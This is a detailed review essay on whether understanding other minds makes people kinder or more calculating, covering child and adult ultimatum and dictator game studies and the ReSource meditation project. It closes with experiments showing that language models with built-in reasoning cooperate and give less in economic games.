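In *Theory of Mind Enhances Preference for Fairness* (2010), Takagishi, Kameshima and colleagues had 34 pairs of Japanese preschoolers play one round of the ultimatum game with ten sweets. The children were about five and a half on average and sat facing each other. The proposer divided the sweets between two sections of a tray. The responder could lift the tray, which sent each child's share down a ramp, or push a lever that dropped all the sweets into a black box.

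Proposers who passed a false-belief task offered 4.70 sweets on average, and those who failed it offered 2.64. The difference is large (*d* = 0.89), and age didn't explain it. But only 11 proposers failed the task, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.3 to 3.8 sweets. Low offers were risky, since responders refused six of the 11 offers of fewer than five sweets and none of the 23 offers of five or more.

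The paper's title calls this a preference for fairness, but the children may only have wanted to keep some sweets. A child who expects a low offer to make a classmate angry enough to push the lever has a selfish reason to offer half. Takagishi and colleagues predicted their result for roughly this reason. To check whether children who pass the task foresee the anger, they asked 34 other preschoolers how a child who got only two of the ten sweets would feel. Ten of the 12 who passed chose an angry face, but so did 15 of the 22 who failed. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that understanding beliefs helps children foresee anger.

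*The Role of Cognitive and Emotional Perspective Taking in Economic Decision Making* (Takagishi, Koizumi and colleagues, 2014), a larger study by some of the same researchers, points more clearly to calculation. It tested 73 pairs of children aged three to six, using ten stickers. After adjustment for age, sex and understanding of emotions, children who passed the false-belief task offered about 1.4 more stickers than those who failed (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). Children who were better at saying how someone would feel, for example after losing a bicycle, didn't offer more. Responders who passed the false-belief task were also less likely to refuse unfair offers, though this just missed significance (*p* = .059). A responder who refuses loses stickers too, so accepting an unfair offer may also be self-interested.

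Neither study included a dictator game. In *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing in Preschool* (2015), Cowell, Samek and colleagues had 98 children aged three to five in Chicago play one. Each child got six stickers and could put some in a bag for another child, who wasn't there and wouldn't get to play. The experimenter turned around while the child decided.

Children who passed a false-belief task gave away fewer stickers than those who failed, and the difference remained after adjusting for age. Judging from the published averages, about one child in five passed. If so, the test statistic implies a gap in giving of about 0.9 standard deviations. This is as large as the gap in the 2010 ultimatum game, but in the opposite direction.

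| | Passed the false-belief task | Failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game (Takagishi and colleagues, 2010) | 47% of the sweets | 26% of the sweets |
| Dictator game (Cowell and colleagues) | 27% of the stickers | 47% of the stickers |

The children who passed behaved much like typical adults, offering nearly half their stickers when the other child could refuse and about a quarter when the other child couldn't. Cowell and colleagues suggest that children who can take another's perspective may understand that keeping stickers has no consequences when the other child can't refuse, and so keep more.

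The children who failed are harder to explain. Neither kindness nor calculation would lead someone to give more when the recipient is powerless, so the two studies must differ in some way besides the power to refuse. Takagishi's children were over a year older on average and faced a classmate, while Cowell's gave to a child they couldn't see. Cowell's youngest children may also have divided the stickers haphazardly. A child who drops six stickers into two bags at random gives away three on average, and the children who failed gave 2.8. Cowell and colleagues think confusion is unlikely, because they had each child point out which bag was whose and repeated the instructions if necessary, but a child could pass that check without thinking much about how to divide the stickers.

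Other research supports the difference between the games more than the idea that mentalizing makes children more selfish. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* reports that children with better mentalizing tend to share more equally in ultimatum games, while most dictator studies find no clear link. Cowell's negative link is unusual. We would expect no link if mentalizing only helps children predict refusals, since that gives them no reason to change what they give as dictators.

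Understanding minds may also make children more generous towards someone who has treated them well. Schug, Takagishi and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, had preschoolers play the ultimatum game face to face and then gave them a turn as dictator. Children who passed a false-belief task were more likely to be generous after their partner had made a fair offer. The partner couldn't refuse a dictator's offer, so fear of losing the stickers can't explain this. But children who expect to play with a classmate again might still have a selfish reason to return a favour.

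### Why older children become more strategic

Most children can pass a simple false-belief task by the time they start school, but many still make low offers in the ultimatum game. Nikolaus Steinbeis, Boris Bernhardt and Tania Singer studied 174 children aged 6 to 13, who divided poker chips with an anonymous child and could later exchange the chips for presents. According to the Max Planck Society's *Poor impulse control keeps children from sharing* (2012), most of the older children offered more when the other child could refuse the offer, while the younger ones offered about the same whether or not the other child could refuse.

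*Decision-making in social contexts in youth with ADHD* notes that dictator gifts (*D* in the earlier example) stayed stable with age in this study. The difference between the games grew because ultimatum offers (*U*) rose, so the older children were more strategic but not more generous.

The researchers linked this change to impulse control. *Fairness Considerations When I Know More than You Do* describes their measure, the stop-signal task, which tests how well someone can hold back a response. Children who did better on it had a larger gap between their ultimatum and dictator offers. Steinbeis, Bernhardt and Singer (2012), in *Impulse Control and Underlying Functions of the Left DLPFC*, also report that, regardless of age, children with greater impulse control and more strategic behaviour differed from other children in the thickness of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain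 region involved in self-control. They conclude that younger children act selfishly because they can't control themselves, not because they don't know right from wrong.

The dictator gifts suggest that self-control does not make children kinder. If younger children gave less because they couldn't resist keeping the chips, they should also have given less as dictators, but they didn't. Poor impulse control seems to have mattered mainly when giving more was in the child's own interest, since a child who couldn't resist keeping 8 chips risked ending up with none.

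Tschechne describes a similar gap between judgment and action among responders. About 85% of the younger children said they wanted to refuse an offer of chips that they thought was unfair, but just under 13% did.

The Max Planck Society says the researchers ruled out intelligence, willingness to take risks and social competence as explanations. Ruling out social competence doesn't rule out mentalizing, because someone can be socially competent for many reasons. *Fairness Considerations When I Know More than You Do* reports that children's ultimatum offers become more strategic between ages 8 and 13, and attributes this to both perspective-taking and impulse control. The two explanations are compatible, because children have a strategic reason to offer more only if they expect a low offer to be refused, and they must then resist the temptation to keep too much.

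Older mindreaders may also learn when they can get away with being less fair. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* quotes David Sally and Elisabeth Hill, who suggest that mindreading first helps children to follow fairness norms and later "to stretch those norms and improvise away from them".

### Autistic children as dictators

Most older children pass simple mentalizing tasks, so it is hard to compare those who pass with those who don't. Autistic children of the same age vary more. Wang, Auyeung and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy, Theory of Mind, and Prosocial Behaviors in Autistic Children*, tested 96 autistic and 167 non-autistic children aged 6 to 12 in Guangzhou, China. Only 25% of the autistic children passed all three mentalizing tasks, compared with 88% of the non-autistic children.

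The children played a dictator game with stickers. The recipient was an imaginary child of the same age and sex, and the experimenters left the room. Autistic children who passed the mentalizing tasks gave 1.03 more stickers than those who didn't, after adjusting for age, IQ, autistic traits, executive function and how much they liked the stickers. If mentalizing only helps people calculate, it shouldn't have affected how much they gave. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.16 to 1.89 stickers) because only about 24 autistic children passed.

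This is the best evidence among these child studies that understanding minds better can go with giving more, even when the recipient can't enforce it. It doesn't show that the children cared more, because children who mentalize better may also find it easier to learn that adults expect them to share. Wang, Auyeung and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their earlier study found no link in non-autistic Chinese children. Chinese parents routinely tell children to share, so most children may do it without needing any social insight.

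Parents' ratings of the autistic children's kindness showed a different pattern from the dictator game. Children whose parents rated them higher on affective empathy were also rated as more prosocial, whereas affective empathy made no difference in the game. Passing the mentalizing tasks made no significant difference to the ratings. The results probably differ partly because the same parents rated both empathy and kindness. But the ratings also barely correlated with behaviour in the game (*r* = −.10), so at least one of the two is a poor measure of how kind these children generally are.

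### Adults: empathy and accurate predictions

*In Others' Shoes* (Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2014) had 116 German students play both games for real money. The students divided 90 units in steps of 10, so they couldn't split them equally. On average they gave 25% as dictators and offered 40% in the ultimatum game, so a little over a third of the average ultimatum offer was strategic.

Empathy predicted neither choice, whether the researchers measured it with a questionnaire or by asking students how strongly they empathized with people in photographs. Skill at recognizing emotions in the photographs didn't predict offers either. Students who said they were more inclined to take others' perspectives gave slightly more as dictators, but this link fell just short of statistical significance and almost disappeared in the ultimatum game. The main analysis included 103 students, enough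 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .27, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link.

In *Explaining altruistic sharing in the dictator game*, Edele, Dziobek and Keller (2013) found that people with more affective empathy gave more as dictators, while cognitive empathy did not predict giving. This fits the idea that feeling for others motivates generosity and understanding them doesn't, but Artinger and colleagues didn't find the effect of affective empathy. With so few studies, it's hard to say which result is typical.

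Neutral games may also give people little to empathize with, because the recipient is usually anonymous and doesn't seem to need anything. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people cooperated more with a partner who seemed needy, even when they knew the partner would not cooperate. But *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) reports that asking dictators to take the recipient's perspective did not increase what they gave.

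Artinger and colleagues also measured mentalizing in a way that suits the games better than photographs do. Each student predicted what other participants had done by dividing 100% among the possible choices, and earned more for better predictions. The score ran from 0 to 2. Under the usual formula for a scale like this, it is

1 + 2*p* − Σ*p*ᵢ²,

where *p* is the probability the student gave to what actually happened and Σ*p*ᵢ² is the sum of the squares of all the student's probabilities.

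The researchers called students fair if they gave more than average as dictators and selfish if they gave less.

| What students predicted | Fair students | Selfish students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator gifts | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Ultimatum offers | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Smallest offer a responder would accept | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| All three | 1.12 | 1.04 |

Fair students were significantly better at predicting what others gave and offered. But someone with no idea who gave each of ten choices a 10% chance would always score 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.10. Four of the six averages for single predictions are below that, so many students must have been too confident in wrong guesses.

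The fair students' advantage may also have little to do with insight. People tend to assume others would do what they would do themselves. The most common choice in both games was to give 44%, the closest option to half, so a fair student who made this assumption would be right more often than a selfish one.

The researchers calculated how much each student's ultimatum offer would have earned on average against everyone else's minimum demands. Among selfish students, those who better predicted what responders would accept earned more, by about 5.7 units out of 90 for each standard deviation of accuracy. Among fair students, accuracy made no significant difference to earnings. The gap between the two groups' estimates is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

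We would expect this result if people use mindreading to pursue whatever they already want, at least when they want money. A selfish proposer has to find an offer that is low but acceptable. A fair proposer who offers 44% anyway will rarely be refused, so predicting the other player's response more accurately would make little difference. The result therefore doesn't show that fair students saw a chance to exploit someone and declined it.

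Scores on the standard mentalizing measures didn't predict how accurate the students' predictions were. The questionnaire covers how people usually behave, and the other measure uses photographs of faces. Neither requires people to predict what a stranger would do with 90 units of money. If these measures miss the ability that matters in these games, researchers who rely on them could wrongly conclude that mentalizing has no effect on strategic behaviour.

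### Machiavellians under threat

Cynical, manipulative people should behave very differently depending on whether others can punish them. Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith (2002) tested part of this prediction in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*. Participants took the Mach-IV questionnaire and played a trust game once with a stranger. Those with higher Machiavellianism scores were about as willing to trust as the others, but much more likely to keep the money when someone trusted them.

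The comparison matters because both choices involve the same people and the same game. Machiavellians had no reason to avoid trusting someone, since trust can earn a selfish player money. They behaved worse when the choice was whether to return the money, which couldn't earn them anything.

In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* (2007), Manfred Spitzer, Urs Fischbacher and colleagues scanned about two dozen men as they divided money with another person. In one condition the recipient could only accept, and in the other he could pay to punish the giver. The men gave much more when the recipient could punish them. Those with higher Machiavellianism scores tended to adjust their behaviour more to the threat of punishment and to earn more overall. They also had more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to possible punishment. Correlations from such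 a small group are imprecise, and brain activity in that region doesn't show what the men were thinking.

Neither experiment suggests that Machiavellians are unusually good at reading minds. The men knew from the rules when the recipient could punish them, so they didn't have to work it out. To exploit a trusting stranger in a one-off game, a player only has to keep the money. These results fit the finding that manipulative people do about average or slightly worse on mentalizing tests. Manipulative people may differ from others mainly in what they do once they know the consequences.

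### What the games leave out

The stakes in these games are small. The children played for sweets and stickers, and Artinger's students earned €14 on average for about two hours of games and tests. Someone who gives away a quarter of a few euros may not give away a quarter of a month's salary. Recipients are also usually strangers, or children the player will never meet, whereas outside the laboratory people usually decide how much to share with family, friends and colleagues, who remember what they did.

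Even a dictator's gift may be calculated. The recipient can't retaliate, but the dictator may want to look good to the experimenter. Cowell's experimenter turned around and Wang's left the room, but a child could probably guess that someone would count the stickers afterwards. Being handed six stickers and told about a child who has none is also a strong hint to share. The economist John List reported in 2007 that adults were less likely to give anything if the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player. Many people who give in the usual game may do so because they think it's expected.

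If people give in the dictator game partly to impress the experimenter, the difference score understates calculation. Suppose Maria gives 1 of her 2 dictator-game coins for that reason. Her ultimatum offer then reflects 4 coins of calculation and 1 of concern, rather than 3 and 2. Mindreading might also increase her dictator gift, because she has to guess what the experimenter will think of her. A positive link between mentalizing and dictator giving, like the one among the autistic children, is therefore weaker evidence of care than it seems.

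The difference can also be large for reasons other than good mindreading. Artinger and colleagues found that students who disliked risk made higher ultimatum offers, so a proposer may offer half out of caution, without any clear idea of what the responder would accept.

Difference scores are also less reliable than the choices they come from. If two choices vary equally between people, have the same reliability *ρ* and correlate at *r*, the reliability of the difference is

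(*ρ* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

If each choice has a reliability of .7 and the two choices correlate at .5, the difference between them has a reliability of only .4. Even if another trait were measured perfectly and its true correlation with strategic fairness were .5, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only about .32. Asking each person to make several choices in both games would help. It would also help to have the same people predict exactly which offers their partner will accept, to see whether those who know a low offer will be accepted go on to make one.

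## Training perspective-taking and training compassion: the ReSource Project

The ReSource Project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer in Germany, gave adults months of practice in thinking about other minds and in feeling compassion. By contrast, an instruction to take someone's perspective changes what people attend to for a few minutes. Between 2013 and 2016, Singer and her colleagues taught the two skills in separate courses and measured what each course changed. This makes the project the most direct test so far of whether adults become kinder by understanding people better or by caring about them more.

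The participants were 332 healthy adults aged 20 to 55, 197 of them women (Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues, 2020, *Differential benefits of mental training types*). By the last test, 26 had dropped out (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018, *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*). The remaining 306 were 92% of the original group, a high share for a course that asked for practice at least five days a week.

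### Three courses

Each three-month course, or module, began with a three-day retreat, followed by a weekly two-hour class and daily practice at home. According to *Know Thy Selves*, another paper from the project, participants spent eight weeks learning the exercises and five more practising them while the researchers ran the tests.

The Presence module trained attention. Participants focused on their breathing or moved their attention slowly through the body. *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices* reports that the researchers told the teachers not to allude to compassion in this module, to see what attention training does by itself.

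The Affect module trained compassion. Participants imagined someone they loved, silently repeated phrases such as "May you be happy", and then extended the wish to strangers and to people they found difficult. They also did a ten-minute exercise with a partner every day, usually through an app. The two took turns describing a difficult moment from the past day and one they were grateful for, while the other listened without responding.

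The Perspective module trained people to think about their own and others' minds. Participants practised watching their thoughts come and go without treating them as facts. In their partner exercise, the speaker retold an event from the point of view of an "inner part", a habitual way of thinking and reacting. Someone might describe a job interview as their inner clown would have experienced it. The listener had to guess which part was speaking. Participants also practised taking the perspective of people they found difficult, and discussed why understanding someone's behaviour is different from approving of it.

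| Group | Enrolled | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training group | 80 | Presence | Affect | Perspective |
| Second training group | 81 | Presence | Perspective | Affect |
| Affect-only group | 81 | Affect | – | – |
| Untrained controls | 90 | Tests only | Tests only | Tests only |

### Why the order matters

Suppose the Affect module raises a score by *A* and the Perspective module raises it by *P*. Everyone's score also changes by some amount *t* in each period, because people get used to the tests. Suppose too that the first training group happens to learn faster, and so gains an extra *g* whatever it is taught. In months 4 to 6, the first group gains more than the second by

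(*A* + *g* + *t*) − (*P* + *t*) = *A* − *P* + *g*.

In months 7 to 9 they have swapped modules, and the second group gains more than the first by

(*A* + *t*) − (*P* + *g* + *t*) = *A* − *P* − *g*.

The average of the two is *A* − *P*, the true difference between the modules. Comparing each group with the untrained controls removes *t* and shows whether a module had any effect.

This only works if a module has the same effect whatever came before it. It might not, since people may find it easier to practise compassion once they have learned to concentrate. The study also had no group that took the Perspective module without first taking Presence. Trautwein and colleagues say they didn't have the money or time for one.

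### Measuring empathy, compassion and mentalizing with the same clips

To measure all three, Singer's team developed a task called the EmpaToM. Participants lie in a brain scanner and watch 48 clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people talking about something that happened to them. Half the clips are neutral and half are sad. *The Aging of the Social Mind*, which used the same task, gives the examples of someone selling things on eBay and someone whose sister has bowel cancer.

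After each clip, participants rate how they feel and how much compassion they have for the speaker. They then answer a three-option question about either what the speaker thinks or the facts of the story. The task measures empathy by how much worse someone feels after the sad clips than after the neutral ones, and mentalizing by how accurately and quickly they answer the questions about what the speaker thinks. The factual questions show whether someone who improves at mentalizing has only become better at remembering or reasoning.

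In *Are strong empathizers better mentalizers?*, Kanske, Böckler and colleagues (2016) found no correlation between empathy and mentalizing in 178 participants tested before training. They got the same result when they added a second test of each ability, and when they compared brain activity instead of scores. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero in a sample this size runs from about −.15 to .15, so there could still be a weak link. But people who are deeply moved by others' troubles are not much more likely than anyone else to understand what others are thinking.

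The EmpaToM uses the same clips to measure empathy and mentalizing, whereas the bullying studies measured empathy with questionnaires and mentalizing with tasks. Empathy is still self-rated, however, and the test covers only unhappy feelings, so a person who shares others' joy but not their sadness would count as unempathic. *The good, the bad, and the cringy* introduces versions with happy and embarrassing stories.

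Although the two abilities are unrelated across people, one can interfere with the other. Kanske and colleagues found that in very emotional situations, sharing someone's feelings can suppress brain activity involved in mentalizing and make people worse at it. A friend who is distraught on your behalf may be slow to notice what you want. In other situations, people have to understand someone before they can feel for them. *The interplay of neural networks enabling social interaction*, the plan for a newer study, includes a clip in which a man hears that the pregnancy he and his partner had hoped for has finally happened, but can only think about having just lost his job. The story sounds happy until you realize he is worried about supporting a family.

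It isn't clear how well EmpaToM scores predict behaviour outside the scanner, a problem shared by most adult mentalizing tests. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* followed people for 14 days after they did the task and found a link between their brain activity during it and their everyday perspective-taking. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a link with accuracy on the task.

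### What happened to mentalizing and compassion

The Perspective module may have improved mentalizing, but the evidence is weak. Trautwein and colleagues estimated that accuracy rose by 0.31 standard deviations in the first training group and 0.23 in the second. At the average of 0.27, a typical trained person would do better than about 61% of untrained people. After correction for multiple tests, the gain was not significantly larger than the change in untrained controls (*p* = .084). On a measure combining accuracy and speed, the Perspective module did significantly better than the Affect module (*p* = .018) but not significantly better than no training (*p* = .122).

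The comparison with the Affect module also makes the Perspective module look better than it was. On the combined score, people did slightly worse after the Affect module than controls over the same months. That difference, which could easily be due to chance, accounts for about a third of the gap between the two modules.

Other results make a real improvement more believable. Participants didn't get better at the factual questions, so the gain probably doesn't come from better memory. People who identified more inner parts in themselves also improved more at mentalizing. *Know Thy Selves* concludes from this that learning to understand oneself improves the understanding of others, but more motivated participants may have put more effort into both. Trautwein and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent. Singer is less cautious in her 2025 review. She writes that mentalizing increased most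 after the Perspective module, but doesn't mention that the comparison with untrained people did not reach statistical significance.

The effect on compassion is clearer. Compared with no training, the Affect module raised compassion by an average of about 0.34 standard deviations across three groups. Trautwein and colleagues give an overall effect of 1.03, but that is the sum of the effects in the three groups. The Perspective module also raised compassion, by about 0.25 standard deviations on average, even though it didn't train compassion directly. The Presence module did not raise compassion.

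The Affect module's effect depended heavily on when people took it:

| Group | Came before Affect | Gain in compassion over the controls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Affect-only group | Nothing | 0.13 (not significant) |
| First training group | Presence | 0.68 |
| Second training group | Presence and Perspective | 0.22 (not significant) |

Trautwein and colleagues suggest that attention training prepares people for compassion training, and that the second group had less left to gain because the Perspective module had already raised their compassion. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The first training group may also have responded unusually well for some other reason.

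The compassion ratings rose more for neutral clips than for sad ones. For the sad clips alone, the Affect module did not raise ratings significantly more than the Perspective module. Trautwein and colleagues argue that participants who just wanted to look good would have raised their ratings for the people who were suffering. But loving-kindness meditation teaches warmth towards everyone, including people the meditator has no particular feelings about, so a participant trying to please the researchers might also report more compassion for people in the neutral clips, such as the eBay seller.

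### Who became more generous

Böckler and colleagues sorted their measures of kindness into three groups. Altruistic behaviour included giving in a dictator game, donating part of €50 to charity, and using up keys in a computer maze to help another player. Norm-driven behaviour meant paying to punish players who divided money unfairly. The third group consisted of questionnaires in which participants rated their own kindness.

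The table shows how much more people changed after each module than the untrained controls did, in standard deviations. The two papers standardize their results differently, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Measure | Presence | Affect | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Compassion ratings | Not significant | 0.34 | 0.25 |
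| Altruistic behaviour | Not significant | 0.30 | Not significant |
| Norm-driven behaviour | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Self-rated kindness | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Only the Affect module significantly increased altruistic behaviour. The average person who took it improved more than about 62% of the controls did. The effect was smaller when measured against no change instead of against the controls (*d* = 0.20). Norm-driven behaviour declined in every group, including the controls, probably because people grew tired of spending money to punish strangers.

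Self-rated kindness rose after every module, and after nine months it was 0.64 standard deviations higher than at the start. But people whose self-ratings rose more did not become more altruistic than others (*r* = −.02), although change scores are noisy and a weak link could have been missed. A researcher who had used only questionnaires would have concluded that all three modules make people kinder.

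The Perspective module therefore made people see themselves as kinder and report more compassion, without measurably making them more generous. It may still have had an effect on generosity that the study was too small to detect. About 150 people took the module and completed the tests, compared with about 85 controls. Even if both groups had changed by the same amount, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 0.27 standard deviations in either direction, which includes an effect almost as large as the Affect module's. The fact that only compassion training had a significant effect on generosity also doesn't show that it works better than perspective training.

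The result is also weak evidence on whether better mindreading makes people more generous, because the module barely improved mindreading. If mindreading caused generosity, and the effect were as strong as the .19 correlation between mindreading and kindness in children, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations in mindreading would raise generosity by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers would have needed about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

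The Affect result is more informative because people gave and helped more without getting better at working out what others think, as we would expect if kindness depends mainly on what people want. But this doesn't prove that compassion was responsible. The first training group had the largest rise in compassion but no significant change in altruistic behaviour over the nine months, while the Affect-only group became more altruistic with hardly any rise in compassion. These differences between groups may be due to chance, since the Affect module's effect on altruism didn't differ significantly between them. The module also taught gratitude and acceptance of difficult emotions, and either could have made people more generous.

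Böckler and colleagues also measured how much more people gave when the other player could punish them, which could show whether perspective training makes people more calculating. They left this out of their main analysis because it wasn't clear that their measures of strategic behaviour belonged together.

### Changes in the brain

Brain scans also showed different changes after each module. Singer describes a study by Sofie Valk and colleagues (2017), who found grey matter changes in regions linked to attention after Presence, to empathy and compassion after Affect, and to mentalizing after Perspective. These changes were related to how much people improved in compassion and mentalizing. Valk, Kanske and colleagues (2023), in *Functional and microstructural plasticity following social and interoceptive mental training*, later studied changes in the brain's activity and fine structure.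 *The Social Connectome* reports similar findings for the connections between brain networks.

This is some evidence that the mentalizing gains were real, because random changes in test scores shouldn't correlate with changes in the brain. But it is weak evidence about kindness, because someone with a thicker or better connected mentalizing region could use the skill to help people or to swindle them.

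### Reasons for caution

People who volunteer for nine months of meditation probably value kindness more than most, and few of them are likely to be ruthless manipulators. If mentalizing serves whatever motives people already have, a study of such volunteers would miss any harm from training selfish people in perspective-taking. The researchers did give everyone a Machiavellianism questionnaire before training, so they could check whether the Perspective module affected high scorers differently.

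*Differential reduction of psychological distress*, another paper from the project, calls the study a randomized clinical trial. But according to *Differential increase of hippocampal subfield volume after socio-affective mental training*, the researchers formed the groups by repeatedly drawing people from a larger pool until the groups were similar in background and personality. The Affect-only group and two thirds of the controls joined about a year after the rest. Matching balances the traits the researchers measured, but people who apply in different years may differ in other ways.

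Participants also knew what they were learning, and after three months of wishing others well, most could guess that a researcher who offers them €50 to donate hopes they will be generous. Böckler and colleagues argue that the untrained controls rule out the possibility that such expectations explain the result, because they took the same tests. But the controls hadn't been taught to be kind, so they had less reason to feel that anyone expected it. The other modules are a better comparison. People who took the Perspective module also practised hard and came to see themselves as kinder, but their behaviour did not change significantly. A general wish to look kind therefore probably doesn't explain the Affect result, though the Affect module may have made that wish stronger.

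No group spent the same amount of time on something unrelated to meditation, such as singing in a choir or learning a language with a partner. The study can show that one kind of mental training differs from another, but not that meditation works better than other ways of spending time with people.

At each round of testing, the researchers used about 90 questionnaires, games, scans and other measures, so some results will be false positives. If they compared all three modules with the controls on each measure, and no module had any effect, they would still expect 13 or 14 significant results at the usual 5% level. The results here are less exposed to this problem than most, because Trautwein and colleagues had registered the EmpaToM as a primary outcome, and Böckler and colleagues combined their altruism measures into a single score and corrected for multiple tests. But no independent team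 has yet repeated the nine-month study, and Böckler and colleagues call for a replication.

### Other research on meditation and kindness

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 earlier randomized trials with 1,685 healthy adults, and could pool the results of 16. On average, meditation increased kindness and related feelings (*r* = .26, or a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations between trained and untrained people). This is nearly twice the Affect module's effect on altruistic behaviour, even though most of the courses were much shorter. The most likely reason is that the earlier trials were less rigorous. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61% of them as weak and none as strong, and many of the compassion trials measured success with questionnaires about the feelings the course had taught.

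Kreplin and colleagues conclude that meditation increased compassion only when the control group did nothing, not when it did another activity. Their figures don't really support this. The correlation was .37 in trials with an active control group and .36 in the others. The .37 correlation fell short of significance only because its confidence interval was wider (−.04 to .78).

They also found that compassion rose significantly only when the meditation teacher was one of the paper's authors (*r* = .42, against .26 in other trials). The difference wasn't significant, but an enthusiastic author could easily influence participants without meaning to. The ReSource Project avoided this by having different people teach, run the tests and analyse the data.

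Later reviews are more optimistic. *Spreading positive change* cites Böckler and colleagues alongside experiments in which people behaved more kindly after a single meditation lasting a few minutes. But an effect that appears so quickly may come from a better mood or from participants picking up on what the researchers want, rather than from a lasting change in what people care about. Singer warns against expecting much from a few minutes with an app. In her project, some improvements in how well people sense their own bodies took six to nine months.

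*The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* describes an experiment with a better control group. People who had taken a short course in compassion meditation helped more in the maze game than those who had practised memorizing things. When the other player couldn't return the favour, those who had practised compassion for longer helped more. The review also discusses whether meditators give more because they care more about others or because they care less about money. A general loss of interest in money is unlikely to explain the ReSource Project's results, because it should also have appeared after the attention training, Presence, which did not significantly increase altruistic behaviour.

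Almost all of this research is about whether people help others, and little of it is about whether they stop harming them. Kreplin and colleagues found no significant effect of meditation on aggression (*r* = .11), but the confidence interval (−.17 to .48) is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a small harm. The ReSource Project's altruism score covers giving, trusting and helping, but not lying or manipulation. Three-year-olds lied to win sweets after lessons about minds. To find out whether perspective training has a similar effect on adults, researchers would have to give trained adults something to gain by deceiving someone.

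## Experiments on language models: does social reasoning change how they treat others?

The ReSource Project took months to change how its volunteers thought about other people. Researchers can often change a language model (a program trained to continue text) within hours and then compare it with an otherwise identical copy.

The simplest way for researchers to change a model's behavior is to edit the prompt, the text the model responds to. In fine-tuning, they train an already trained model further on a small set of examples so that its answers become more like them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

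These experiments are better evidence of what changes a model's behavior than of its motives. A model gains nothing from points in an economic game, so its choices show which answers its training and prompt make likely, but not what it would give up for someone else.

### Reasoning models in cooperation games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether writing out reasoning steps before answering affects how language models cooperate. In their public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and choose whether to keep them or put them in a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote 15 reasoning steps.

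Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, each with and without built-in reasoning, in 100 one-off trials of each game.

| Model | Average gift as dictator | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
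| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Arithmetic alone can lead a model to stop contributing, even if it doesn't understand the other players. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back (2 × 100/4), and so loses 50 whatever the others do.

The dictator game is stronger evidence that the models were calculating payoffs. Better mindreading gives a dictator no selfish reason to give less, but all four reasoning versions gave less. In one trial of the public goods game, GPT-4o compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting in five reasoning steps, the last of which was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

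But Li and Shirado didn't measure mentalizing, so they can't rule out that it changed too. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links reasoning to more robust performance on mentalizing tests. Reasoning also can't be the only influence on cooperation, since DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning and Claude usually cooperated even with it.

Better social reasoning might even have helped the selfish models earn more. In Li and Shirado's ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o models earned more than five times as much as groups of four o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less. A selfish player who foresaw that drop would have had a reason to contribute more.

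Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, looked at the reasons models gave in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round, each copy could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

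More reasoning sometimes went with more cooperation. As the researchers increased the reasoning effort of o3-mini, another reasoning model, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, though the last figure comes from a single run.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify the models' explanations. Models whose cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than increasingly cooperative models to appeal to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The increasingly cooperative models were 63 points more likely to give cooperative arguments and 38 points more likely to talk about influencing the game, which may involve thinking about how others will respond.

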